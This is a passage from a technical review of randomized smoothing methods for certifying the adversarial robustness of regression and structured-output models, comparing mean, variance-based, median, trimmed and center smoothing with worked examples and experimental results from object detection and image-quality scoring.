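| Always 0.6 | 100,000 copies | 3.81σ | 0.24σ | 1.54σ |
| 1.0 on 45%, 0.4 on 55% | exact | none | 0.44σ | 0.84σ |
| 1.0 on 45%, 0.4 on 55% | 100,000 copies | none | 0.42σ | 0.73σ |

In the first case, voting certifies a radius sixteen times as large as the mean does. Using the distribution instead of the mean closes this gap completely in theory, but only partly in practice, because the sampling margin is wide near the end of the range.

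In the second case, the two methods disagree on the answer as well as the radius. Voting returns the other class, with a radius of 0.13σ, and averaging returns A. If the scores are well calibrated, averaging gives the better answer, because the network was certain of A on nearly half the copies and scored it only slightly below the other class on the rest. If the network tends to be wildly overconfident on some noisy inputs, voting is safer, because it limits the influence of each copy. Neither certificate shows which of these conditions holds.

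Intermediate maps are possible too. Squaring the scores and rescaling them to add up to one turns 0.6 into 0.69 and 0.4 into 0.31. This doubles the mean-only radius to 0.50σ in the first case but reduces it from 0.44σ to 0.30σ in the second. Sharpening the scores moves the average towards the vote, so it shares the vote's advantages and disadvantages.

### Output limits and outliers

The standard objection to averaging is that many numerical outputs, unlike class scores, are unbounded. If the output can be arbitrarily large, the bounded-mean certificate gives no guarantee, because an attack might raise the probability of an enormous value that almost never occurs under noise at the clean input.

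Averages are also sensitive to outliers. *RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) points out that a sample average has a breakdown point of zero, meaning that a single bad output can move it by any amount, whereas a vote tolerates any number of bad outputs short of a majority. Suppose one noisy copy in 1,000 makes the speed estimate 200 km/h too high. At the clean input, this adds 0.2 km/h to the average. But with ε/σ = 1, the shift bound allows the share of bad copies to grow from 0.1% to 1.8%, and the error to 3.7 km/h.

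The defender can clip the outputs to a chosen range, and Rekavandi and colleagues note that quantities such as an angle or a position within a known area have natural limits anyway. Clipping makes the certificate valid, but a wide range makes it weak, as the speed table showed. Trimmed smoothing instead discards the extreme outputs before averaging, which makes it closer to taking the median. The defender can also keep the plain average and replace the limits with other information about the outputs.

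### RS-Reg and the accepted range

*RS-Reg* keeps the average and changes the guarantee. The user names a range of acceptable outputs, such as 50 to 60 km/h, and a probability P with which the output must stay inside it. Rekavandi and colleagues first certify the base model run once on a noisy input, with no averaging. If the output falls in the range with probability pA at the clean input, the shift bound keeps that probability at P or higher up to the radius

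σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

With pA = 0.99 and P = 0.8, the radius is 1.48σ. If a model has several outputs, its radius is the smallest of the radii for the individual outputs. The argument is the same as for majority voting, with "in range" and "out of range" as the two labels and a threshold of P instead of one half, so it doesn't require the model's outputs to be bounded.

The average requires more, because a few extreme copies could pull it out of range even if most copies are in range. Rekavandi and colleagues assume known output limits and calculate how many copies can be bad, meaning out of range, before the average leaves the range. Suppose the accepted outputs average 55, the range is 50 to 60, and the output can be anywhere from 0 to 200. If every bad copy returns 200, the average passes 60 once more than 5/145 of the copies, about 3.4%, are bad. Each copy must then be in range with a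 probability of about 96.6%, and using this in place of P gives a radius of only 0.51σ.

Within this smaller radius, the average of a large sample is almost certain to be in range, whereas the guarantee for a single noisy run was only 80%. But the stronger guarantee assumes that the accepted outputs still average close to the center under attack, which samples at the clean input cannot confirm. Rekavandi and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable when the range is narrow and symmetric.

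The "discounted" certificate drops this assumption and also holds for a finite number of copies. It treats every accepted output as if it were at the edge of the range, so the user has to allow a wider range for the average. If the range is widened from 50–60 to 40–70, the average stays within it even when about 7% of the copies are bad, and the radius rises to 0.86σ.

The experiments confirm that output limits are the main weakness. On a two-dimensional test function, averaging gave slightly larger radii than the base model, and only at points that met the assumption. The discounted version did better. The second test used a network that estimates a camera's position from a photograph. It covered 120 images of one outdoor scene, with an accepted error of 5 metres. Averaging ten noisy copies reduced the position error, but the certified radii were smaller than for the base model, which Rekavandi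 and colleagues attribute to the wide output limits. They estimated pA from 200 copies at a confidence level of only 75%, so even those radii are less certain than is usual for majority voting.

In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) object that *RS-Reg* guarantees the average stays near f(x), the base model's output for the clean input, while the user receives the smoothed model's output. They add that centering the guaranteed range on the smoothed output instead would invalidate the proof, because that output depends on random samples.

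The complaint is largely right, though *RS-Reg* is inconsistent about where it centers the range. Its definition of robustness uses the true value, while its theorem for averages uses the base model's output. Centering on the true value is reasonable for a test set, where it measures accuracy and robustness together, but the true value is unavailable in deployment. The randomness seems easier to fix, at least for the single-run certificate. The defender could choose the center from one batch of noisy copies and estimate pA from a fresh batch, just as the voting procedure picks a candidate top label before counting votes for it.

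Zhang and Frank's other criticism would still apply after that fix. Sorting outputs into "in range" and "out of range" discards how far apart they are. An output of 60.1 is treated the same as one of 200, so the certificate for the average has to be based on the worst case.

### A certificate from the variance

Zhang and Frank certify |g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ t directly, where t is the largest change in the smoothed answer that the user will accept. They use C, the variance of the base model's output over the noise at the clean input, in place of output limits.

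The derivation uses the density ratio from the shift bound. Write w for the moved Gaussian's density divided by the original one. Averaging f over the moved Gaussian is the same as averaging f·w over the original, so

g(x + δ) − g(x) = E[f·(w − 1)].

A ratio of densities averages to 1, which means w − 1 averages to 0. Subtracting the constant g(x) from f therefore changes nothing:

g(x + δ) − g(x) = E[(f − g(x))(w − 1)].

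By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of f − g(x) is C. The average square of w − 1 is the variance of w, which depends only on the two Gaussians. With s = ε/σ and a standard normal variable v, the ratio is w = exp(sv − s²/2). Since E[exp(2sv)] = exp(2s²), the average of w² is exp(2s² − s²) = exp(s²), and the variance of w is exp(ε²/σ²) − 1. So

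|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ √( C (exp(ε²/σ²) − 1) ).

Setting the right-hand side equal to t and solving for ε gives the certified radius:

R = σ √( log(1 + t²/C) ).

Zhang and Frank derive the same formula by finding the base model whose average moves the most among all those with variance at most C. For that model, f − g(x) is proportional to w − 1, which is exactly the condition for equality in Cauchy–Schwarz, so the radius is the largest that can be certified from the variance alone.

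If the speed estimates have a standard deviation of 2 km/h and the user accepts a change of 5 km/h, then C = 4 and the variance formula gives a radius of 1.41σ. The bounded-mean certificate with limits of 0 and 200 gives only 0.07σ for the same tolerance. The variance formula does better here because the estimates vary little. If every output were either 0 or 200, with an average of 55, the variance would be as large as possible and the formula would give 0.06σ, slightly less than the bounded-mean certificate.

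This answers the part of the objection about limits, since the formula holds for unbounded outputs. It answers the part about outliers less fully. If one copy in 1,000 is 200 km/h too high, the variance rises from 4 to about 44, and the radius falls from 1.41σ to 0.67σ. The certificate still holds, but an error in 0.1% of the outputs cuts its radius by about half.

### Adding the gradient

The variance measures how much the output varies, but not in which direction. Zhang and Frank add ‖G‖, the length of the smoothed model's gradient, which measures how steeply the average rises in its steepest direction.

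The calculation splits both factors of the previous one into a linear part and a remainder. The best linear approximation to f over the noise has slope G, and it accounts for σ²‖G‖² of the variance. That leaves C − σ²‖G‖² for the remainder. The linear part of w − 1 has variance ε²/σ², leaving exp(ε²/σ²) − 1 − ε²/σ². Linear parts and remainders are uncorrelated, so the cross terms vanish. The linear parts together move the average by at most ε‖G‖, when the attack follows the gradient, and Cauchy–Schwarz limits the rest. The largest possible change is

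ε‖G‖ + √(C − σ²‖G‖²) · √(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1 − ε²/σ²).

This expression has no simple inverse, but it rises steadily with ε, so a bisection search can find the radius at which it reaches t. For the true gradient, it never exceeds the variance-only bound because it uses the same variance plus one more fact about the model.

The gain is greatest when the tolerance is small compared with the spread. If the standard deviation is still 2 km/h and the smoothed model is flat at x (‖G‖ = 0), the radius rises only from 1.41σ to 1.50σ for a tolerance of 5 km/h, but from 0.25σ to 0.58σ for a tolerance of 0.5 km/h. Without the gradient, the certificate has to assume that all the variation comes from a slope at x that the attacker can exploit immediately. At the other extreme, if the base model is exactly linear, the second term is zero and the radius is σt/√C, which is 2.5σ for the 5 km/h tolerance.

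The formula needs only the length of the gradient, which pairs of noisy copies are enough to estimate. Estimating every component would take far too many samples for images with many thousands of coordinates. If two copies have noise vectors e₁ and e₂, the product of their two outputs, multiplied by e₁·e₂, averages to σ⁴‖G‖². For outputs with known limits, Zhang and Frank also add the limits and the mean to the constraints and solve for the worst case numerically. In their tests, that version certified larger radii on average than trimmed smoothing.

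The sampling guarantee is weaker than for votes, which have exact confidence limits. Zhang and Frank split the failure probability between the variance and the gradient, then use the upper confidence limit for the variance and the worst gradient length within the gradient's confidence interval. These intervals are asymptotic because they assume the estimates are normally distributed, which is only approximately true for any finite sample. Zhang and Frank acknowledge this and report that the approximation was accurate with 10,000 copies or more.

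That check covers the models they tested, but no sample size is enough for every unbounded model. Suppose a speed estimator returns 10 million km/h with a probability of one in ten million. This adds about 10 million to the variance, enough to make the certificate useless. Yet about 999 in 1,000 samples of 10,000 noisy copies would miss this output and give a small variance estimate and a falsely large radius. Known output limits prevent this problem and make exact confidence limits for the variance possible, though wide output limits would again reduce the certified radius.

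## Median smoothing for numbers

Median smoothing returns the median of the base model's outputs on noisy copies of the input. If a speed estimator returns about 55 km/h on nearly every noisy copy and 10 million km/h on one copy in ten million, the median stays at about 55. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the scheme to certify object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a photograph. The sides of a box can lie anywhere in the image, and the certificates for averages were too weak for numbers with such a wide range.

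### The case for the median

Chiang and colleagues proposed median smoothing as an alternative to the bounded-mean certificate, which depends on the average output and the output limits. The median certificate doesn't require limits, because the median stays the same however much an output above it grows. Rare outliers therefore have little effect. The certificate also becomes tighter when the noisy outputs are closer together.

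Suppose the speed estimates follow a normal distribution around 55 km/h with a standard deviation of 2 km/h. At ε = σ, the median provably stays between 53 and 57 km/h, even if the outputs are unbounded. The bounded-mean certificate, with output limits of 0 and 200 km/h, guarantees only that the average stays between 11 and 131 km/h.

### Percentile smoothing and its certificate

The certificate for the median uses other percentiles of the same outputs, so Chiang and colleagues define the scheme for any percentile. Here h_p(x) is the p-th percentile of f(x + noise). For upper bounds, this is the smallest value y with P(f(x + noise) ≤ y) ≥ p. For lower bounds, it is the upper end of the values y with P(f(x + noise) ≤ y) ≤ p. The two definitions agree when the outputs are continuous. The median is the case p = 0.5.

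The main lemma states that for every input change δ of length at most ε,

h_a(x) ≤ h_p(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x),

where a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

The proof of the upper bound applies the shift bound to a single event:

1. Let t = h_b(x). By definition, the event "the output is at most t" has probability at least b at x.
2. After the attack, the shift bound keeps the probability of that event at Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) − ε/σ) or more.
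3. Since Φ⁻¹(b) = Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ, this lower limit is exactly p.
4. So at least a share p of the outputs at x + δ are at most t, which means that the p-th percentile there is at most t.

The lower bound follows in the same way with the directions reversed. For the median, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, so the two percentiles are Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ):

| ε/σ | Lower percentile | Upper percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.1 | 59.9 |
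| 0.5 | 30.9 | 69.1 |
| 1 | 15.9 | 84.1 |
| 1.44 | 7.5 | 92.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 97.7 |

Chiang and colleagues used ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, so ε/σ was 1.44. No matter how an attacker changes the image within distance ε, the new median lies between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the outputs at the original image.

This bound is the best possible given only the output distribution. If the base model's output depends only on the input's position along the attack direction and rises steadily in that direction, then for every t, the inputs with output at most t form a half-space, and the median moves all the way to the stated percentile.

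The table also shows how many outliers the certificate can tolerate. At ε/σ = 1.44, up to 7.5% of the outputs can be far too high without affecting the upper bound. If one copy in 1,000 is 200 km/h too high, the upper bound is unaffected until ε reaches 3.09σ, and then it jumps by about 200 km/h. The bound also jumps at small perturbations when the outputs form separate groups. If 60% of the copies give 50 km/h and 40% give 80, the median is 50 but is guaranteed to stay there only up to ε = 0.25σ. Beyond that, the upper bound is 80.

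### From samples to valid bounds

The true percentiles are unknown, so the defender runs the base model on n noisy copies of the input and sorts the outputs into order statistics K₁ ≤ K₂ ≤ … ≤ Kₙ. For the upper bound, the defender needs a rank q high enough that K_q is almost certainly at or above the true percentile h_b(x).

K_q is too low only if q or more of the outputs fall below h_b(x). Each output does so with probability at most b, independently of the others, so the binomial distribution limits the risk. The probability that K_q is a valid upper bound is at least

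Σ C(n, i) bⁱ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to q − 1.

The defender takes the smallest q for which this sum reaches the required confidence, and finds the rank for the lower bound by symmetry. Chiang and colleagues print the sum with i running from 1 to q, which would select a rank one place too low.

The experiments used 2,000 noisy copies and a confidence of 99.999% for each bound. The ranks are then about 100 and 1,900, so the sampled certificate runs from roughly the 5th to the 95th percentile of the sample instead of the 7.5th to the 92.5th. The ranks depend only on n, ε/σ and the confidence, so the defender can compute them once and use them for every image. The high confidence is useful because an image needs many bounds. Ten boxes with five coordinates each need 100 bounds, two per coordinate, and the chance that any of them fails is at most one in a thousand.

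The number of copies also limits how large a perturbation can be certified. Even the largest output, Kₙ, is a valid upper bound only if at least one copy's output probably landed at or above the true percentile. With 2,000 copies at this confidence, that condition fails beyond about ε = 2.53σ. *Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) gives a limit of 3.295σ for 2,000 copies, but that figure leaves no margin for sampling error.

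The lemma covers the exact median at the attacked input, but a deployed model outputs the median of a sample. With 2,000 copies, the sample median almost always lies between the true 45th and 55th percentiles. Applying the lemma to those percentiles accounts for the sampling error and, at ε/σ = 1.44, raises the upper percentile from 92.5 to 94.1.

### Location dependence, skewness and blurring

Chiang and colleagues make three complaints about averages. One, which they call location dependence, is that the bounded-mean certificate is loosest when the average is halfway between the output limits and tightest near either limit. For an image 640 pixels wide and ε/σ = 0.5, the certificate confines a box side at pixel 320 to between 197 and 443, and one at pixel 32 to between 10 and 81. They add that this makes a system more vulnerable to attacks on the middle of the range. That doesn't follow,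 because a loose certificate doesn't show that an attack exists. But the certificate is still much less useful for objects in the middle of a picture, where photographers tend to put them.

Skewness is the pull of outliers on the average. The bounded-mean certificate makes it worse by ignoring how concentrated the outputs are. Later work has weakened this criticism. The distribution-based certificate of Kumar and colleagues uses the concentration, though it still needs a lower limit on the output to bound how far the average can fall. Zhang and Frank replaced the output limits with the variance.

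Averaging can blur the prediction itself, and a better certificate for the average cannot fix that. If a detector finds one box on some noisy copies and a different box on the rest, the average box may fit neither object. The median of a single number is always a value that the base model returned, provided the defender picks one of the two middle values when n is even. When Chiang and colleagues smoothed a continuous one-dimensional function with noise of σ = 0.5, the median followed the original more closely than the average, which was too high at one point and too low at another. The advantage is less certain for a whole box, because taking the median of each side separately can combine sides from different boxes.

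### Certifying an object detector

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and an objectness score, the detector's confidence that the box contains an object. The length and order of the list vary between noisy copies of the image. If the detector misses a dog on one copy, every later box moves up one place, and the medians mix the dog's coordinates with those of a car.

Chiang and colleagues reduced this problem by sorting the boxes, either by objectness score or by the location of their centers. They also split the boxes into bins by label, by position in a three-by-three grid, or by both, and handled each bin separately. With bins split by label, a missed dog no longer affected the boxes for cars. They padded lists that were too short with infinity. The median stays finite as long as only a minority of the values are infinite, whereas a single infinite value makes an average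 infinite.

Each box then has five numbers, four for its sides and one for its label, and each number gets its own lower and upper bound. The label counts as certified only if its two bounds are equal. For the sides, the method checks all 16 combinations of lowest and highest positions and keeps the one that matches the true box worst. It measures the match by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. If the worst combination scores above 0.5, the box is certifiably correct.

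The main experiment tested YOLOv3, a detector already trained on the MS-COCO collection of everyday photographs. It used 5,000 images, with σ = 0.25, ε = 0.36 and 2,000 noisy copies per image. YOLOv3 had not been trained on noisy images, so a denoiser cleaned each copy before detection.

Chiang and colleagues measured average precision, which combines precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) with recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds) over a range of objectness thresholds. For the certified version, they counted only certifiably correct boxes and calculated precision from the largest number of boxes that any allowed perturbation could produce. The table gives the results, in percent, with boxes sorted by location.

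| Bins | Average precision | Certified | Average precision, no denoiser | Certified, no denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.51 | 1.24 | 5.85 | 0.14 |
| By label | 29.75 | 3.32 | 8.58 | 0.32 |
| By location | 28.90 | 2.67 | 8.03 | 0.32 |
| By both | 32.04 | 4.18 | 9.49 | 0.44 |

Without smoothing, YOLOv3 had an average precision of 48.66%, so even the best smoothed version lost about a third of it. The denoiser made the largest difference. Sorting by objectness score instead of location usually gave a lower average precision, 17.60% without bins and 30.32% with both kinds.

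A more accurate detector did not help. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN both scored above 50% before smoothing but only about 30% after it, with certified scores of just 1.67% and 1.54%. Chiang and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. The results show that accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to which detector to smooth.

The 4% figure needs careful interpretation because average precision is roughly a product of precision and recall, and both were low. At an objectness threshold of 0.8, certified precision was 29.73% and certified recall was 11.44%. The smoothed detector's recall was only 20.87% before any attack, so the certificate covered just over half of the objects the detector found. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised certified recall to 14.71% but cut certified precision to 10.14%.

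Chiang and colleagues also varied the perturbation size on 500 images at the 0.8 threshold:

| Perturbation size | Recall, certified (%) | Precision, certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 13.46 | 63.13 |
| 0.25 | 10.79 | 41.39 |
| 0.36 | 9.10 | 28.86 |
| 0.50 | 6.78 | 15.82 |

Without an attack, precision was 89.30% and recall 16.07%. Precision falls faster because the number of extra boxes that an attack might create grows quickly with ε.

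Chiang and colleagues tested how tight the certificate was by attacking their most robust smoothed detector with Dense Adversary Generation, a method that follows the detector's gradients. Within the same perturbation size, the attack cut recall by only 1.1%. The certificate had allowed recall to fall from 16.07% to 9.10% on the 500 images, so they conclude that it is probably quite loose.

They are probably right, since the certificate assumes that each side of a box moves as far as the shift bound allows and that all four sides move in the most harmful combination at once, which a single perturbation may be unable to do. The ranks add a further margin for sampling error. But the attack was also weak, with 20 steps and each gradient estimated from five noisy copies, so a stronger one might have done more damage. The true loss of recall lies somewhere in the wide gap between what the attack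 achieved and what the certificate allows.

The method also multiplies the computation needed to run the detector by 2,000. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the certified figures are far below what real applications need. They claim only that theirs was the first certified defence for object detectors and that it required no retraining.

### Scoring image quality

Image-quality models predict how people would rate a picture. They return a single number, which avoids the difficulties with lists of boxes. People have a reason to attack these models, because developers use them to compare compression and enhancement software and can win a comparison by raising the score without improving the picture. *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a video encoder with an option that sharpens frames to raise its score on one popular measure.

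They tested 25 defences against 14 attacks on seven quality models, including median smoothing and several forms of majority voting. To make voting possible, they divided the score range into ten equal classes, with one more at each end. The table gives the average change in score caused by the attacks, as a percentage of the score range, and the rank correlation with human ratings.

| Defence | Change in score (%) | Correlation, attacked | Correlation, clean |
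|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 2.5 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Voting with one-step diffusion denoiser | 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Median | 10.2 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Median with denoiser | 12.6 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The median scores moved more than the voting scores, but the comparison is uneven. Voting returns one of 12 classes, so an attack that moves the score within a class appears to have no effect. The voting methods also abstained on 5% to 10% of images. Each attack on these defences used only ten images. The median's certificates limited the change to about 1.3% of the range, so many of the attacks must have exceeded the certified perturbation size.

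Shumitskaya and colleagues focused on the accuracy that median smoothing loses. Noise hides the fine textures and compression marks that a quality model relies on, and an ordinary denoiser may remove them along with the noise. They trained a small denoiser to restore the pixels, and also to make the quality model rank the cleaned images as people do and give each one the same score as its original. The table gives results for two image collections at σ = 0.18 and ε = 0.36, averaged over five quality models. The loss is the drop in rank correlation with human ratings, and the width is the distance between the certified bounds as a percentage of the score range.

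| Version | KonIQ loss | KonIQ width (%) | CLIVE loss | CLIVE width (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median alone | 0.38 | 5.3 | 0.43 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary denoiser | 0.14 | 6.8 | 0.06 | 8.3 |
| Quality-trained denoiser | 0.09 | 4.3 | 0.04 | 7.1 |

On CLIVE, the median alone has the tightest bounds and by far the worst scores. The noise probably explains both, because it makes pictures look alike and the model then rates them similarly. Tight bounds are of little use if the rating barely depends on the picture.

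An attack on 100 KonIQ images at ε = 0.36 raised the undefended models' scores by an average of 5.0% of the range. With the quality-trained denoiser and median smoothing, the average rise was 0.14%, far below the certified limit of about 2.1%. This is weaker evidence that the limit is loose than the detector experiment provides, because Shumitskaya and colleagues designed the perturbations against the undefended models and reused them on the smoothed ones. Smoothing also made scoring an image about 300 times slower.

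*FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) saves time by adding the noise inside the model. The large part of the network runs once and produces 512 features, and only a small scoring module processes the 2,000 noisy copies of those features. Without a certificate, this takes about 33 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.4 seconds for median smoothing with a denoiser, and the scores keep a rank correlation of about 0.91 with human ratings at every noise level tested. With a certificate, it takes 6.9 seconds.

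However, the median's guarantee covers changes to the features, which the paper converts into changes to the image by treating the network as linear near the input. A real network can amplify a change more strongly a short distance from the input, so the resulting radius is an estimate, not a proven bound.

The same experiments suggest that resistance to outliers may not matter much for this task. With noise on the image and no denoiser, the mean, trimmed mean and median all had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.66 at σ = 0.1 and 0.38 at σ = 0.25. The quality models apparently produced few extreme scores, so the choice among the three made little difference to the correlation.

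### Trimmed smoothing

Trimmed smoothing lets the defender choose how strongly to resist outliers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a successor to *RS-Reg*. The smoothed model sorts the n noisy outputs, drops the k lowest and the k highest, and averages the rest. The result ranges from the ordinary average, when no outputs are dropped, to the median, when only the middle one or two remain.

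As in *RS-Reg*, the user chooses an accepted range and the probability P of staying inside it. The certificate relies on the fact that trimming removes all out-of-range outputs if there are at most k of them, even when they all lie on the same side. The average of the remaining outputs is then in range. If more than k outputs are out of range, one may remain after trimming, and since the outputs are unbounded, the proof assumes that it pulls the average out of range.

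The rest is a binomial calculation. If each output is in range with probability q, the smoothed answer is in range with probability at least

Σ C(n, i) (1 − q)ⁱ qⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k.

Let q* be the smallest q for which this sum reaches P. With pA again the probability of an in-range output at the clean input, the certified radius is the single-run radius from *RS-Reg* with q* in place of P:

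σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(q*)).

The table gives the results for 50 noisy copies. The values in the middle column hold when each output is in range with probability 0.9. The last column gives the radius for pA = 0.99 and P = 0.8, the same values as in the *RS-Reg* example.

| Outputs dropped at each end | Answer in range, at least | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Single noisy run, no averaging | 90% | 1.48σ |
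| 0 (mean) | 0.5% | none |
| 5 | 62% | 0.91σ |
| 8 | 94% | 1.20σ |
| 10 | 99% | 1.36σ |
| 24 (median) | above 99.9% | 2.15σ |

Trimming too few outputs can be worse than not smoothing. At the edge of the single-run radius, 20% of the outputs may be out of range, so dropping 10% at each end can leave some of them in the average. In this example, the defender must drop at least 12 outputs at each end to get a larger radius than a single run gives.

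The certified radius never shrinks as k grows, so the median's radius is at least as large as that of any lighter trimming. Trimming less can improve accuracy, because when the outputs follow a normal distribution, a sample median needs about 57% more copies than an average to be equally precise. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues present the trimmed share as a way to trade this precision against the radius. The guarantee holds for any number of copies and accounts for the randomness of the final answer. In their camera-position tests, trimming lowered the certified median error at every perturbation size.

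For the median, the percentile certificate is stronger. With 1% bad outputs, exact probabilities and many copies, the trimmed certificate approaches a radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.99), or 2.33σ. If half of the bad outputs are too high and half too low, the percentile certificate gives 2.58σ, because it checks the two ends of the range separately and outputs that are too low don't count against the upper end. Zhang and Frank also object to the center of the guaranteed range, as they do for *RS-Reg*.

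Trimming works best when the unusual outputs are few and lie at the extremes. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that will either turn left now or wait for another vehicle to pass. If both outcomes are common among the predictions, a moderate trim leaves many of each, and their average is a path the car would never take.

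## Center smoothing for outputs with a distance

Center smoothing returns the center of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the base model's outputs. A ball is everything within a given distance of its center, so the method works for any outputs with a distance between them, including images, sets and others that have no natural order and often no sensible average. When the output is a single number, the method returns the midpoint of the shortest interval that holds at least half the outputs, which usually differs from the median if the outputs are skewed.

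### The case for a center

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) introduced the scheme for models with structured outputs, such as transcripts and images. Attackers have made speech recognisers transcribe any phrase they chose and made MRI reconstruction models miss tumors. Two structured outputs almost never match exactly, so a certificate can't guarantee that the output will stay the same, the way it can for labels. Center smoothing instead lets the user choose a distance that suits the task, and it bounds how far the smoothed output can move, as measured by that distance.

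One alternative to center smoothing is to treat each output as a long list of numbers and average the lists, but this brings back the average's problems with output limits and outliers. With center smoothing, an output outside the ball can be arbitrarily far away without affecting the center. Another alternative is to certify each part separately, such as the label of every pixel in an image. Kumar and Goldstein object that the uncertainty builds up over the pixels of a large image, often leaving some undecided. Center smoothing needs only one certificate because it uses a single distance between whole outputs.

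These arguments depend on choosing a good distance. The certificate bounds only that distance, so the output could still change in harmful ways that the distance doesn't measure.

### Why the answer moves by at most 2R

Here d is the distance and g(x) is the smoothed answer at input x. If several balls have the same smallest radius, g(x) can be the center of any of them.

Let R be large enough that the ball of radius R around g(x) still holds more than half of the outputs after any input change of size ε or less. By the shift bound, this is true if the ball holds a share above Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs at the clean input x. For ε = σ, that threshold is about 84.1%.

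The proof then takes four steps, where x′ is the attacked input:

1. The ball of radius R around g(x) holds more than half of the outputs at x′.
2. The smoothed answer g(x′) is the center of the smallest ball that holds at least half of those outputs. The radius of that ball is at most R, because the ball in step 1 also qualifies.
3. One ball holds more than half of the probability and the other at least half. Together they hold more than all of it, so they must overlap. Let y be a point in both.
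4. The point y is within R of g(x) and within R of g(x′). By the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, g(x) and g(x′) are at most 2R apart.

The argument requires only that the distance is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. It doesn't use coordinates or averages, and two different outputs may have a distance of zero. If a distance depends on direction, the user can replace it with the sum or the larger of its values in the two directions.

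Suppose a robot estimates where a cup stands on a table, and the noisy estimates scatter around one point with a standard deviation of 1 cm in each direction. The smallest ball that holds half of them has a radius of 1.18 cm. For ε = σ, R is 1.92 cm, so an attack of that size can move the smoothed answer by at most 3.84 cm.

### Finding a center from samples

In practice, the defender has only a sample of outputs, and even then the exact ball is hard to find. For a general distance the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Kumar and Goldstein therefore consider only the sampled outputs as possible centers. Their prediction procedure, Smooth, works as follows:

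1. Run the base model on n noisy copies of the input.
2. For each output, find the median of its distances to all the outputs. Choose the output with the smallest median as the center, and use that median as the radius of its ball.
3. Run the base model on n fresh copies and find the share of outputs that land in the ball.
4. Subtract a margin for sampling error, √(ln(2/failure probability)/2n). If the result is below 1/2 − Δ, or the margin itself is larger than Δ, abstain. Otherwise, return the center.

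In most experiments n was 10,000 and the failure probability was 0.005, which gives a margin of 0.017. The parameter Δ, set to 0.05, allows for sampling error. The overlap argument needs two balls whose probabilities sum to more than 1. A ball found from a sample may hold slightly less than half the probability, so the procedure accepts any ball that holds at least 1/2 − Δ and requires the other to hold more than 1/2 + Δ. A larger Δ makes abstention rarer but weakens the certificate.

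With these settings, the model abstains if fewer than 46.7% of the fresh outputs fall in the ball. The ball held half of the original sample, so this happens only when that sample was very unrepresentative. Unlike in majority voting, an attacker can do little to cause abstention, because some ball always holds half of the outputs, however widely they scatter.

Choosing a sampled output as the center increases the bound from 2R to 3R. Suppose the best possible ball has radius r. Any two outputs inside it are at most 2r apart, so a ball of radius 2r around any one of them covers all the others, and the smallest median distance is at most 2r. At the attacked input, r is at most R, so the ball around the smoothed answer has a radius of at most 2R. The distance through the overlap is then at most R + 2R = 3R.

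The extra R covers the worst case. In the cup example, some sampled estimate almost certainly lies very close to the true center, so the actual loss is tiny. The certificate must still include R, because the defender sees the outputs only at the input received and does not know how they would be arranged after an attack. For Euclidean distance, better approximations bring the factor close to 2. If the outputs come from a short list, the defender can check every possible center and get a factor of exactly 2.

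The restriction also avoids the blurring that averages can cause, because the smoothed answer is always something the base model produced.

### Turning the center into a certificate

The second procedure, Certify, finds the output bound for a chosen perturbation size:

1. Use Smooth to find the center.
2. Run the base model on m fresh noisy copies and measure how far each output is from the center.
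3. Compute p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/2 + Δ) + ε/σ), the share of outputs that the ball must hold at x to keep more than 1/2 + Δ after the attack.
4. Add a sampling margin of √(ln(1/failure probability)/2m) to p, and call the result q.
5. Set R̂ to the distance within which a share q of the m outputs fall. The output bound is 3R̂.

Kumar and Goldstein generally used a million copies for this part, with another 0.5% chance of failure, for a total of 1%. The table shows both versions of the bound for the cup example. The sampled version uses 10,000 copies, as in their face-detection test.

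| ε/σ | Share in ball, exact (%) | 2R (cm) | Share in ball, sampled (%) | 3R̂ (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1 | 3.1 | 75.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 84.1 | 3.8 | 88.6 | 6.3 |
| 1.5 | 93.3 | 4.7 | 96.4 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 5.5 | 99.95 | 11.7 |

In the last row, R̂ is the fifth-largest of the 10,000 distances, so five outliers can make the certificate useless. Beyond ε = 2.01σ, q exceeds 100% and the procedure fails. A million copies would reduce the 11.7 cm to about 8.7 cm.

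Much of this loss is avoidable. The margin comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality and covers every percentile, but the certificate needs only one. The binomial calculation that Chiang and colleagues used for the median would also work here. At the same confidence, it would replace the fifth-largest distance with roughly the 135th-largest and reduce the bound from 11.7 cm to about 8.8 cm, without more runs of the base model.

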